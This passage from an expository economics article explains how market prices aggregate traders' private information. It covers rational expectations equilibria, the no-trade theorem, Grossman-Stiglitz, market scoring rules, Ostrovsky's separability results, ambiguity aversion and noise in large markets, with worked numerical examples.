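new state price ∝ old state price × probability of all the signals given that state.

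In the earlier example with 2 units of wealth in A and 3 in B, the security for A cost 0.60, so the odds were 1.5. Seven signals for A and three for B multiply these odds by 5.06, which raises the price of A to about 0.88. An outsider who read 0.88 as a probability would overestimate the probability of A. But a trader who compares the odds implied by the two prices recovers the factor of 5.06 exactly, without knowing anyone's wealth or tastes. Milgrom and Stokey reasonably consider learning from price changes more plausible than a model in which traders must interpret a single price on its own. Learning this way requires complete markets and a round of trading before the information arrives.

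### A market with no equilibrium

*The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (Allen and Jordan, 1998) reviews the general existence results and a simple economy in which no equilibrium exists. The usual reference for such failures is a 1977 paper by David Kreps. Zame's version has two equally likely states, heads and tails, and two goods, apples and pears. Each of two traders owns one apple and one pear, and the two prices sum to 1, so each trader has 1 to spend.

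One trader knows whether the state is heads or tails. She wants to spend 2/3 of her wealth on apples under heads and 1/3 under tails. The other trader doesn't know the state and has the opposite tastes, so he would like to spend 1/3 of his wealth on apples under heads and 2/3 under tails. If he can't tell the state, he spends 1/2. There are two apples, so the price of an apple is half of what the two traders together spend on them.

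If the price differs between heads and tails, the uninformed trader learns the state from it. Total spending on apples is then 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 in both states, so the price is 1/2 in both, which contradicts the assumption. If the price is the same in both states, he learns nothing from it. The traders then spend 2/3 + 1/2 on apples under heads and 1/3 + 1/2 under tails, so the price is 7/12 under heads and 5/12 under tails. These prices differ, which contradicts the assumption again, so no price map works.

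The example depends on the two traders' tastes cancelling exactly. If the uninformed trader wanted to spend 0.35 and 0.65 instead of 1/3 and 2/3, the prices with full information would be 0.508 and 0.492, and an equilibrium would exist in which he could tell the states apart. Tastes can't cancel this way among the ten traders, because an Arrow security pays the same to everyone and good news about A makes all of them value it more.

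### If everybody learns, why does anybody trade?

Nobody bets in the equilibrium at 0.835. Milgrom and Stokey proved more generally that private signals can't lead to any trade if traders are risk-averse, they agree on how to interpret evidence, and the initial allocation is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no trade could benefit one person without harming another. Their no-trade theorem also assumes common knowledge that everybody finds a proposed trade acceptable, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

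Their example shows why common knowledge matters. Two people consider a one-dollar bet on an event E. A clue numbered 1 to 5 relates to E as follows.

| Clue | Probability of this clue and E | Probability of this clue and not E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first person learns only which of the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains the clue. The second learns only which of {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} contains it. Suppose the clue is 3. The first person gives E a probability of 0.20/0.30, or 2/3, and the second gives it 1/3. If they consider only their own information, the first is happy to bet on E and the second is happy to bet against it.

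Suppose they think further. The second person would refuse if the clue were 1, since E would then be likely. So if the first person knew only that the clue was 1 or 2, she could infer from his acceptance that it was 2, which is bad for her, so she should refuse. By the same reasoning, he should refuse if he knows that the clue is 4 or 5. Both would therefore accept only if the clue were 3. E would then have a probability of exactly 1/2, so even slightly risk-averse people would decline.

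Actual markets have plenty of trading, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail there. People may want insurance, disagree about what a piece of evidence means, or not reason this carefully about each other. The theorem is still compatible with aggregation, because it rules out trades but allows prices to change. In Milgrom and Stokey's revealing equilibrium, the price reflects all the signals even though nobody trades. They add that other equilibria may reveal less. Even in those, a trader who has seen how prices changed can ignore her own signal, because it would not change her belief.

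### Would anybody pay for a signal?

So far the traders have received their signals for free. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), asked what happens if information costs money. If the price reveals everything, a trader who pays for a signal does no better than one who reads it from the price, so each would rather stop paying. But if nobody pays, the price contains no information, and a trader may gain by becoming the only informed one.

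In the ten-trader market, a trader with log utility and 100 units of wealth who alone had a signal for A could buy 40 securities at a price of 0.50. The opportunity would be worth about 2 units to her. If signals cost less than that, nobody buying them is not an equilibrium, and neither is anybody buying them. Grossman and Stiglitz prove this for a share market with CARA traders. Let a be their risk aversion, c the cost of information, and n the variance of the part of the return that money can reveal, divided by the variance of the rest. Without noise, no equilibrium exists if and only if

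e^(ac) < √(1 + n),

which is the condition for information to be worth its cost to a lone buyer.

The argument assumes that the lone buyer can trade at an unchanged price. Milgrom and Stokey reject this assumption, because other traders would infer her news from her attempt to trade. Hu and Qin (2006) reach a similar conclusion in Grossman's 1976 model. There, a trader has no reason to acquire information even if nobody else has any, so an equilibrium exists in which nobody acquires it. This avoids the contradiction. Prices would fully reveal any private information that traders acquired, but because they acquire none, nobody can learn any from the price.

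Grossman and Stiglitz's solution is to let the supply of shares also vary for reasons that traders cannot observe. Uninformed traders then can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or low supply, so informed traders keep an advantage that repays their costs. In equilibrium, the squared correlation between the price and the information is 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n, where a is traders' risk aversion, c is the cost of the information, and n is the variance of returns that the information explains divided by the variance it leaves unexplained. If the information explains half of the variance, so that n is 1, and ac is 0.05, the squared correlation is about 0.89. Prices therefore cannot reveal costly information perfectly, but they can come close when the cost is low. Few shares would then change hands, because traders would have nearly identical beliefs.

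The paradox is most severe in markets where prices could reveal the most. Grossman and Stiglitz consider adding a security that pays 1 if the return is above its mean and 0 otherwise, which is close to an Arrow security. Traders could then remove the effect of the unknown supply by comparing the two prices, and they would no longer gain from buying information. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that there cannot be as many securities as states of nature.

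This conclusion applies to information that people acquire in order to trade. Hayek's shipper learns about empty cargo space by doing his job, and would know about it even if he could earn nothing from it in a securities market. Grossman and Stiglitz cite Hayek for the view that markets matter only when information is costly, but much of the knowledge in his examples is a by-product of other work. A complete market could combine such knowledge even if traders earned nothing from having it, though they would then have no reason to do further research.

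### How does a signal get into the price?

If the price makes each trader's signal redundant, no trader has a reason to act on her signal, so it is unclear how the price came to reflect those signals. This is the hardest problem, and it remains even when information is free.

Suppose an auctioneer asks each of the ten traders how many securities she would buy at every possible price, given what she would infer from that price. At 0.835, a trader would infer seven signals for A, consider the price fair and buy nothing. At 0.692, she would infer six signals and again buy nothing. Whether their own signal is for A or B, traders would buy nothing at each of the nine prices that correspond to between one and nine signals for A. All nine prices, from 0.04 to 0.96, would therefore clear the market, and the auctioneer could not tell that 0.835 is the right one.

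Milgrom and Stokey acknowledged the problem at the end of their paper and said that only a model of how prices form could solve it. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that assuming rational expectations removes the need for such a model, because every trader can supposedly calculate the equilibrium price already. Glycopantis and Yannelis argue in *Non Implementation of REE Allocations as a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* that some rational expectations equilibria cannot result from a game in which players move in a definite order and update their beliefs as they go.

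The objection is right that the definition identifies a price at which the market could settle without explaining how the market would reach it. This doesn't show that the market can't reach it. Traders keep using their signals if the price reveals only part of the information, as in Diamond and Verrecchia's 1981 model with noisy supply. They may also have private information about what the asset is worth to them personally, as Rahi and Zigrand assume in *Information Acquisition, Price Informativeness, and Welfare* (2018), though an Arrow security pays every holder the same.

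The most direct answer is to let people trade one after another. The first of the ten traders would face a price of 1/2, which reflects none of the signals. As long as somebody will trade with her at that price, she has every reason to use her own signal.

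## Does trading, round by round, bring out the information?

Suppose the ten traders take turns, and each moves the price to her own estimate. The first has a signal for A and moves the price from 0.50 to 0.60. The second starts from 0.60, adds her signal for A and moves the price to 0.69. If the third has a signal for B, she moves the price back to 0.60. Once all ten have traded, the price is 0.835, whatever order they trade in. Nobody has to know the equilibrium price map in advance, because each trader only has to update the current price with her own signal.

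Trading brings out the information round by round only if somebody takes the other side of every trade, traders act on their honest estimates, and each estimate reveals the signal behind it.

### A market maker that pays for information

Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, which he introduced in 2003, takes care of the other side. A scoring rule is a formula for grading forecasts. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast y gets a score of −(x − y)², where x is what the security turns out to pay. Hanson's idea was to let many people share one scoring rule. A trader changes the posted forecast from y₀ to y, and once the outcome is known she receives the new score minus the old one:

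(x − y₀)² − (x − y)².

The first trader, who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.60, gains 0.09 if A occurs and loses 0.11 if B occurs. If her probability for A is π, her expected gain from moving the price from y₀ to y is (π − y₀)² − (π − y)², which is highest when y = π. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast maximises the expected score, as is the case here.

The arrangement is equivalent to a securities market. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, note that an automated market maker selling Arrow securities can reproduce any market scoring rule in which traders report probabilities. The first trader would make the same gain of 0.09 or loss of 0.11 by buying 0.2 securities at an average price of 0.55.

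Each trader pays for the previous score, so the payments cancel along the chain and the sponsor owes only the last score minus the first. With an opening price of 0.50, the sponsor owes at most 0.25, an amount it can multiply to make the stakes worthwhile. Because the sponsor expects to lose money, the no-trade theorem doesn't rule out trading. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) mentions Ford, Chevron and General Electric among the companies that have used such markets internally.

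### Agreement without aggregation

Honest traders who keep moving the price will end up agreeing. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people, Ann and Ben, share a prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, the probabilities must be equal. If it is common knowledge that Ann's probability is q, then her probability must be q under every signal that public information hasn't ruled out. An outsider with only the public information averages over those signals, so the outsider's probability is also q. The same argument applies to Ben, so both agree with the outsider and therefore with each other.

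In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis described how people could get to that point by taking turns announcing their current probabilities. For example, if the clue is 3 in the previous section's bet with five numbered clues, the first person knows that it is 3 or 4 and announces a probability of 2/3 for the event. She would have announced a different number with any other information, so the second person, who knows that the clue is 2 or 3, can work out that it is 3. He announces 1/2. He would have announced 3/4 if the clue had been 4, so now she also knows that it is 3 and agrees on 1/2, which is the pooled posterior.

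But the process can also stop before anyone learns anything. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin and see only their own result, and a security pays 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. Whether Ann has heads or tails, the probability that Ben's coin matches hers is 1/2. She announces 0.50 either way, so Ben learns nothing about her coin, and she learns nothing about his when he also announces 0.50. Their estimates stay at 0.50 however many rounds they trade, even though their two results together determine what the security will pay.

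Something similar could happen in an election market. Chen and colleagues imagine an analyst in Washington who knows whether a candidate's result in the Iowa caucus will match her result in the general election, and a voter in Iowa who knows how the caucus will go. If all four combinations of results are equally likely, both value a contract on the general election at 0.50. A second contract on the caucus would solve the problem. The voter would trade in it, and the analyst would learn the caucus result from the price and so know whether the candidate will win the general election.

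### Trading on "both heads"

Ann and Ben do better with an Arrow security that pays 1 only if both coins land heads. The opening price is 0.25, and Ann moves first.

| Ann's coin | Ben's coin | Price after Ann's move | Price after Ben's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0.50 | 1 |
| Heads | Tails | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Tails | 0 | 0 |

If Ann has heads, Ben can infer this from her move to 0.50, and he then knows the answer. If she has tails, she already knows the answer. The price is correct after two moves in all four cases.

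The guarantee that Arrow securities aggregate information applies to a contract that pays on one complete combination of everything the traders know. In the coin example, the traders' information distinguishes four states. A contract on "both heads" pays in one of them, so the guarantee covers it. The contract on matching coins pays in two, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, although it too pays 1 if one thing happens and nothing otherwise. It would be an Arrow security if we listed only two states, "match" and "no match", but that list would omit distinctions the traders can make. The guarantee doesn't cover a contract on who wins an election either, because the candidate could win in many ways that different traders know something about.

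An outsider also can't tell whether the coins match if the price of "both heads" drops to 0. Adding a contract on "both tails" fixes this, since the two prices add up to the probability of a match.

Chen and colleagues prove that only a complete market, one that covers every such state, is certain to reveal the probability of every event regardless of who knows what. Even if the organiser cares about a single event, a guarantee can require almost half as many separate securities as there are states. For a US presidential election, they count more than 2⁵⁰ possible state-by-state results. An organiser who knows exactly what each trader might know can manage with one security, though a strange one. It could pay 1 if Ann has heads or 10 if she has tails, plus 100 if Ben has heads or 1,000 if he has tails. A final price of 101 would then mean two heads, and 1,010 would mean two tails.

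### Which securities can get stuck?

Ostrovsky defines the difference between the two contracts precisely. He assumes that traders' pooled information determines what a security is worth. A security is non-separable if, under some common prior, every trader expects it to be worth the same amount v whatever signal she receives, even though its actual value differs from v in at least one possible state. Otherwise, it is separable. The matching-coins contract is non-separable because the prior under which both coins are fair meets this condition.

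An Arrow security on one full state of information is always separable. Suppose all traders agree on a price strictly between 0 and 1 whatever their signals. Then no trader can ever rule out the state in which the security pays, because a trader who did would value the security at 0. So they can't rule it out together either, which contradicts the assumption that their pooled information identifies the state.

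The security for A in the ten-trader market is also separable, though it doesn't fit this description because A can occur with any combination of the ten signals. Traders who don't mind risk can treat it as a security worth the pooled posterior, which rises with the number of signals for A. Ostrovsky shows that any security whose value is an increasing function of a sum of traders' signals is separable. If no trader's estimate depended on her signal, the security's value would be uncorrelated with each signal and therefore with their sum. But a value that rises with the sum can be uncorrelated with it only if the value is constant.

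### Will traders be honest?

So far Ann and Ben have reported their true estimates, but they might earn more by misleading each other. Suppose they trade the "both heads" security under the quadratic rule, and Ann has tails, so she knows it is worthless. If she honestly moves the price from 0.25 to 0, she earns 0.0625. She could instead move it to 0.50, as if she had heads, and lose 0.1875. If Ben believes her and has heads himself, he moves the price to 1. Ann then moves it to 0 and earns 1. Ben has heads half the time, so lying earns her 0.3125 on average, five times what she earns by being honest.

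Ben should therefore be suspicious of Ann's moves, and she should take his suspicion into account. Ostrovsky proves that if a security is separable, its price still converges to the value that the traders' pooled information supports, under every common prior and in every equilibrium, including those in which traders bluff or hold back.

He proves this for risk-neutral traders in two kinds of market. In the first, which uses a market scoring rule, traders take turns infinitely often within a fixed period. The second adapts a 1985 model by Albert Kyle, in which informed traders submit orders at the same time as noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to information. Competitive market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price equal to the security's expected value given that total. Auctions take place halfway through the trading period, halfway through what remains,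 and so on without end.

The proof for the scoring rule tracks the beliefs of an outsider who has no signal but sees every trade and knows the traders' strategies. On average, her next belief must equal her current one, since otherwise she should already have changed it. Because her beliefs are also bounded, they must converge. Suppose they converge while she still considers two different values of the security possible. Separability then implies that at least one trader, with some probability, estimates a value different from the price, and that his expected profit from correcting the price doesn't shrink to zero as trading goes on. In equilibrium he would not keep passing up that profit. So the outsider must become certain of the value in the limit, and because her beliefs are right on average, she must be certain of the correct one. The price must converge to that value too, since otherwise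 even she could make money by moving it.

Ostrovsky shows that for a non-separable security, under some prior, there is an equilibrium in which the price stays at some value v. Every trader repeats v, and none can gain by doing anything else.

This result is much stronger than the existence of a fully revealing equilibrium, because it covers every equilibrium and explains how the information gets into the price. It also answers Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin's 1990 objection that a trader large enough to move prices may be able to hide his information. In Ostrovsky's models, a single informed trader always ends up revealing what he knows, and Ostrovsky attributes Laffont and Maskin's opposite conclusion to specific features of their model.

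The theorem doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists, although Ostrovsky shows that one does in a version of the Kyle market where traders choose from a limited set of order sizes. With several informed traders and a finite number of equally long rounds, he has to exclude equilibria in which a trader's activity keeps the price much further from that trader's own estimate than it would be without him. It isn't known whether such equilibria exist. The theorem also doesn't limit how many rounds the process can take. Ostrovsky cites a result by Dimitrov and Sami that, for traders with independent signals under a logarithmic scoring rule, no equilibrium is certain to resolve all uncertainty in a finite number of rounds.

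The failures are less worrying if they require an exact coincidence. If Ben's coin lands heads 51% of the time, Ann values the matching-coins contract at 0.51 when her own coin is heads and 0.49 when it is tails, so her first honest trade reveals her coin. Almost any change to the prior has this effect when traders are honest. Ostrovsky notes that strategic traders in the scoring-rule market also aggregate information under almost every prior if they don't randomise, but he leaves open what happens if they do. Rounding to the nearest cent could still hide Ann's coin, since both her estimates would round to 0.50 if Ben's coin landed heads 50.1% of the time.

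### How many rounds does it take?

*Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2002) treats trading as a computation in which each of n traders holds one bit of the input, a 0 or a 1. In every round, all traders bid their honest estimates at once, and the price is the average bid. They then revise their estimates and bid again.

They find that the price of a security that pays either 1 or 0 reaches the right value under every prior if and only if the payoff is a weighted threshold function. Such a security pays 1 when a weighted sum of the bits reaches a fixed level. "Both heads" qualifies, since it pays when the number of heads reaches two. So does a security that pays if at least six of the ten traders received a signal for A. "Match" doesn't qualify, because it pays for zero heads and for two but not for one.

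The price settles in at most n rounds, because each informative price gives the traders one new linear equation in the unknown bits, and n independent equations determine n bits. Feigenbaum and colleagues also construct cases that take at least n/2 rounds. With ten traders, the worst case is therefore between five and ten rounds, which is not many for a real market. But the argument assumes that traders bid honestly, that everybody knows how the price is formed, and that prices have unlimited decimal places. Chen and colleagues extend the first part of the result, showing that honest traders under a market scoring rule always aggregate their information in finitely many rounds if and only if the securities are separable.

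### Signals that overlap and signals that complete each other

Ann's bluff worked because each of their coins, hers and Ben's, is more informative to someone who already knows the other. We can measure how informative a coin is by how much it reduces the expected squared error of a forecast of "both heads". Ben's coin reduces it by 0.0625 for someone who knows neither coin, but by 0.125 on average for someone who already knows Ann's. Signals like these are called complements. In the ten-trader market, the first signal reduces the expected squared error by 0.0100 and the second by only about 0.0092. Those signals are substitutes, because each is less informative to someone who already knows another.

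*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows that the false agreement in the matching-coins example can't happen when signals are substitutes. It builds on a result by Scott Aaronson, who found that the amount of communication two people need to reach approximate agreement doesn't depend on how much they know, but left open whether the estimate they agree on is accurate. The paper proves that if the signals are substitutes, two people who nearly agree must both be close to the pooled posterior, however little they have told each other.

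The condition has to hold at every stage of the conversation, not just at the start. In one of their examples, two people see the same coin toss, and each also receives a private bit. The bits match 90% of the time after heads and 10% of the time after tails, and the two people have to estimate the probability that the bits differ. Most of the information comes from the shared toss, so overall the signals are substitutes. But once both people account for the toss, they agree on 10% or 90%, and neither can learn anything more from the other's estimate.

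The guarantee is also loose. If a quarter of the expected squared gap between the two estimates is at most ε, their expected squared error is at most 10ε^(1/3). Guaranteeing a typical error of at most 0.1 therefore takes a typical gap of at most about 0.00006. This is a worst-case bound, so actual errors may be much smaller.

When signals are substitutes, traders also have a reason to trade early, because other people's trades will make their own signals less valuable. Frongillo and colleagues cite Chen and Waggoner's finding that, roughly, a strong form of the substitutes condition is what makes it an equilibrium for everyone to reveal everything at the first opportunity. Ostrovsky describes an earlier result that honest trading is an equilibrium under the logarithmic scoring rule if signals are independent given the outcome. This result applies directly to the ten traders. "Both heads"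 is separable but has complementary signals, so its price will eventually reach the right value, though traders may spend many rounds misleading each other first.

### Risk aversion and the bid-ask spread

Ostrovsky's traders don't mind risk. Iyer, Johari and Moallemi (2014), in *Information Aggregation and Allocative Efficiency in Smooth Markets*, allow traders to be risk-averse and ask what the market maker must do to bring out their information. The main condition is that, in the long run, the price per unit is the same for a tiny purchase as for a tiny sale. If a trader's estimate is 0.61 and the market maker sells at 0.63 and buys at 0.57, she has no reason to trade, so nobody learns what she knows. With no gap between the two prices, even a very risk-averse trader gains from a small enough bet whenever her estimate differs from the price.

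Under this condition, the traders' information comes out in every equilibrium in which their holdings settle down, if there is an Arrow security for each outcome that affects payoffs and the signals are independent given the outcome. The ten traders' signals are independent in this sense. Ann's and Ben's coins are not independent in a market on "match", because once we know that the coins match, either one reveals the other. Automated market makers can meet the smoothness condition, but Iyer and colleagues point out that many financial exchanges don't, because they impose a minimum price step.

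An outsider who knows the prior and the traders' strategies can then infer the pooled posterior from the history of trades. The final price still includes the usual adjustment for risk, however. This adjustment disappears if at least one trader is risk-neutral, because she would keep trading until the price matched her probability.

### When traders have no single probability

Arrow securities are no longer guaranteed to bring out the traders' information if the traders are averse to ambiguity, like Norman's representative agent, and judge each trade by its worst case. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2024), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, illustrate this with a security that pays 1 if Britain votes for Brexit, where the other two possible states are a vote to remain and a cancelled referendum. The first trader knows only whether the referendum has been cancelled, and the second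 knows only whether the result is a vote to remain. The true state is Brexit, and the market maker opens at a price of 0.

With a single prior, the first trader raises the price because she knows that the referendum went ahead. The second trader infers this from her move. He already knows that the result isn't a vote to remain, so he moves the price to 1.

Now suppose that the first trader considers any probability of Brexit from 0 to 0.4 reasonable. Under the quadratic rule, she would lose 0.04 in the worst case by moving the price to 0.20 and would lose nothing by leaving it at 0, so she leaves it. She would have done the same if the referendum had been cancelled, so the second trader learns nothing from her choice. If he is equally cautious, the price stays at 0 for good, even though their combined information shows that the security will pay 1.

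Whether the traders' information comes out here depends on the opening price, which a market maker sets without any information. If the price opened at 0.10, the first trader would again leave it alone, because 0.10 is within her range. But she would have moved it to 0 if the referendum had been cancelled, so the second trader could infer from her inaction that the referendum went ahead, and he would move the price to 1.

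Galanis and colleagues show that prices can also get stuck when every probability the traders consider is above zero. They define a smaller class of strongly separable securities, which do aggregate information among such traders, and they find support for this in the laboratory. But they prove that no security is strongly separable for every possible distribution of information among traders. An organiser who doesn't know what the traders know therefore can't choose a security that is sure to aggregate their information, whereas an Arrow security would work if the traders had precise beliefs. This is a serious problem for markets on unprecedented events, where traders are least likely to have precise probabilities.

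### Can traders buy their way out?

A trader in a stuck market might look for more evidence. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) lets traders in Ostrovsky's scoring-rule market buy extra signals before each move. Because the sponsor pays traders, a trader can profit from a signal before others learn it from the price, which makes the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox less of an obstacle.

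In one of their examples, a security pays 0, 1, 2 or 3 in states 1 to 4, which have probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. One trader knows whether the state's number is odd or even, and the other knows whether it is one of the two outer states or one of the two inner ones. Whatever the state, both value the security at 1.5, so the price stays there. Suppose the state is 1, and the first trader buys a weak signal that makes this state seem somewhat more likely. She moves the price to 1.2. The second trader knows that the state is 1 or 4, and that she would have stayed at 1.5 in state 4. He therefore infers that the state is 1, moves the price to 0, and profits from the signal she bought.

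A little extra evidence can thus bring out much more information than it contains. Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that any security with a different payoff in every state will aggregate information once signals are cheap enough, no matter how information is distributed among the traders. They compare the market with a poll that averages traders' estimates after each has bought whatever signals are worth the cost. As signals get cheaper, the poll improves gradually, whereas the market in their example becomes fully accurate as soon as signals are cheap enough for one trader to start buying them.

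Contracts like "match" are an exception, and they can fail at any positive signal cost. Suppose the coins match 99% of the time, with two heads as likely as two tails. Both traders then value the contract at 0.99 whatever they see. Under the quadratic rule, even a signal that revealed the answer would be worth only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so nobody would pay more than that for it. If signals become cheaper, they are still not worth buying when the prior chance of a match is high enough. But the average error from this kind of failure is small, because a price of 0.99 is badly wrong only once in a hundred cases.

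Galanis and Mikhalishchev find that, without extra signals, only two kinds of security other than constant payoffs are safe for every distribution of information. One is the Arrow security, including versions that pay some other pair of amounts. The other pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another, and the same intermediate amount in all the rest. Combining several Arrow securities into one contract generally loses the guarantee, as would happen if Ann and Ben combined "both heads" and "both tails" into a single contract on "match".

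## Do more traders make the price more accurate?

A larger market usually contains more evidence, but its price doesn't necessarily reflect that evidence. Suppose the market for A has a thousand traders instead of ten, with the same prior and the same kind of signal. If 600 signals favour A and 400 favour B, the odds of A given all the signals are 1.5²⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁵ to 1. But if the traders have log utility and equal wealth and don't learn from the price, the price is still their average belief, 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.52.

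| Traders | Signals for A | Price without learning | Pooled posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.52 | 0.692 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.52 | 0.983 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.52 | 0.9997 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.52 | practically 1 |

Having more traders does make the price easier to interpret. In a large market, the price will be close to 0.52 if A is true and close to 0.48 if B is true. With ten traders, luck in the signals typically moves the price by about 0.03, and when A is true, the price is below 1/2 about one time in six. With a thousand traders, the typical deviation is 0.003. Somebody who knows how the price forms can then treat 0.52 as near-proof of A, but reading it as a 52% chance of A reveals almost nothing.

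To make this inference, a trader must know how many people are trading. With seven signals for A among ten equally risk-tolerant CARA traders, the price implies odds of 1.176, and raising these to the tenth power gives the pooled odds. A trader who thinks the price came from five people raises them only to the fifth power and gets odds of 2.25, or a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.835. She would be willing to sell the security at 0.75, losing an average of 0.085 on each one.

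The same mistake is harmless when the evidence is overwhelming. Someone who thought there were five hundred traders instead of a thousand would infer odds of 1.5¹⁰⁰, which still leaves no practical doubt about A. Miscounting therefore matters most in small markets and in large ones where the signals split almost evenly.

### Does the noise grow with the market?

Traders on a real exchange can't work backwards this precisely, because noise traders also move the price. In 1980, Martin Hellwig worked out how much a price can reveal in a very large market with this kind of noise. *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots* (Kuhle, 2024) sets out a version with infinitely many traders who have CARA utility with risk aversion g and no useful prior information. Each trader sees a share's payoff plus a private error with standard deviation s. The supply of shares per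 trader varies randomly with standard deviation k.

A trader buys more shares the further her estimate is above the price, and fewer the more risk-averse or uncertain she is:

demand = (estimate − price) / (g × variance of her estimate).

Her estimate gives her own signal a weight equal to that variance divided by s². The variance cancels, so at any given price, a signal one unit higher makes her buy 1/(gs²) more shares. Private errors average out across so many traders, so a payoff one unit higher raises demand by 1/(gs²) shares per trader. A drop in supply of the same size has the same effect on the price, so the price is only as informative as a signal of the payoff with an error of standard deviation gs²k.

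Precision is the inverse of variance, and the precisions of independent signals add up. After seeing both her own signal and the price, a trader has an estimate with precision

1/s² + 1/(gs²k)².

Suppose that s is 4, g is 0.25 and k is 0.5. The price's error then has a standard deviation of 0.25 × 16 × 0.5 = 2, half that of the trader's own signal. When she combines the two, her precision is 1/16 + 1/4, a standard deviation of about 1.79. Pooling the signals of all the traders would reveal the payoff exactly, since there are infinitely many of them, so the noise still keeps much of their information out of the price.

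Better signals help more than this addition suggests. If s drops from 4 to 2, each trader's own precision increases fourfold, but the precision of the price increases sixteenfold, because traders also trade more aggressively when their signals are more precise.

In the model of Diamond and Verrecchia (1981), in *Information Aggregation in a Noisy Rational Expectations Economy*, by contrast, more traders eventually remove the effect of noise. There are T traders, and each starts with a random number of shares that only she knows. These holdings are independent and have variance V. If h is the precision of the prior, q is the precision of each signal and risk aversion is 1, each trader ends up with precision

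h + q(Tq + V)/(q + V), which equals h + q + (T − 1)q × q/(q + V).

The second form means that, on top of the prior and her own signal, a trader learns as much from the price as she would from seeing a fraction q/(q + V) of the other traders' signals. If V equals q, this fraction is one half. A trader in a market of nine then has the equivalent of five signals, her own and half of the other eight, and a trader in a market of a hundred has the equivalent of 50.5. The fraction stays the same as the market grows, but the equivalent number of signals increases without limit, so the price eventually reveals the payoff.

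The two models have different limits because they make different assumptions about noise per trader. When people need cash for unrelated personal reasons, their trades partly cancel out. A hundred times as many traders then produce only ten times as much total noise, so noise per trader shrinks towards zero as the market grows. When a common cause such as a financial panic makes many people sell at once, total noise grows in proportion to the market, and noise per trader stays the same. García and Urošević (2011), in *Noise and aggregation of information in large markets*, call the first kind of noise diversifiable and the second systematic. They don't try to settle which is more realistic, though they cite evidence from Barber, Odean and Zhu that noise trading has a systematic part. Any systematic part eventually dominates in a large market, so Hellwig's limit seems the safer guide for exchanges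 where many people react to the same events.

Even diversifiable noise doesn't guarantee an accurate price if information costs money. García and Urošević let traders decide whether to buy a signal, as in the Grossman-Stiglitz model. If the number of informed traders grew faster than the noise, the price would reveal everything and nobody would pay for signals. So in equilibrium the two grow at the same rate. With independent personal noise, quadrupling a large market roughly doubles the number of informed traders, and the extra ones just offset the extra noise. If the payoff has a variance of 1, the variance that remains after seeing the price is

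(e^(2ac) − 1) × the signal's error variance,

where a is risk aversion and c is the cost of a signal. This doesn't depend on the number of traders at all. If ac is 0.05 and the error variance is 4, about 0.42 of the variance remains, so the price removes 58% of the uncertainty however many people join. Cheaper or better signals would improve the price, but further traders would not. In a market of machine-learning traders, more participants can even reduce welfare, according to Ellis, Piccione and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning*, whose model a later section discusses.

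Noise is also useful. Diamond and Verrecchia argue that without it, no equilibrium can be fully revealing if signals affect the price only through traders' demands. Suppose one trader has good news and another has bad news. Swapping their signals leaves the pooled evidence unchanged, so the fully revealing price is P either way. Now suppose both have good news. At P, each sees what she saw in one of the earlier cases and demands the same amount, so the market still clears at P, even though the evidence is now stronger and a fully revealing price would have to be different. A little noise removes this contradiction, and the equilibrium can then come as close to full revelation as one likes.

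Their evidence that actual asset prices reveal only part of what people know comes from inflation statistics. When the US government publishes its consumer price index, each individual price behind it is already known to at least one trader. If share prices fully aggregated this knowledge, the announcement would not affect them, but William Schwert found in 1981 that it measurably moves the stock market. This is evidence against full aggregation, but not necessarily evidence of noise, because a shopkeeper who knows the price of bread may never trade shares on that knowledge.

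### When traders can move the price

Hellwig's traders make sophisticated inferences from the price but ignore how their own orders affect it. In a small market, a buyer with good news has a reason to hold back, since a large order would raise the price she pays and reveal what she knows. In *Toward a Strategic Foundation for Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, Reny and Perry (2006) ask whether this problem disappears as the market grows, using a model without noise traders. In their double auction, every buyer submits the most she would pay for one unit, and every seller submits the least he would accept. The auctioneer then picks a price at which supply equals demand.

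The first example has infinitely many traders, half of whom own a unit. An unknown state ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each trader's signal x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and ω. The good is worth x + ω to a trader with signal x. In equilibrium, every trader bids 3x. There are half as many units as traders, so the price is the median bid. The median signal is ω/2, so the price is 3ω/2.

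For example, if ω is 0.8, the price is 1.2. A trader whose signal is 0.5 bids 1.5 and gets a unit worth 1.3 to her. A trader whose signal is 0.3 bids 0.9 and doesn't get a unit, which would be worth only 1.1 to him. No trader would want to change her bid after learning ω, which anyone can calculate from the price. Signals get into the price because traders have to bid before they see it, so each bid depends on the trader's own signal.

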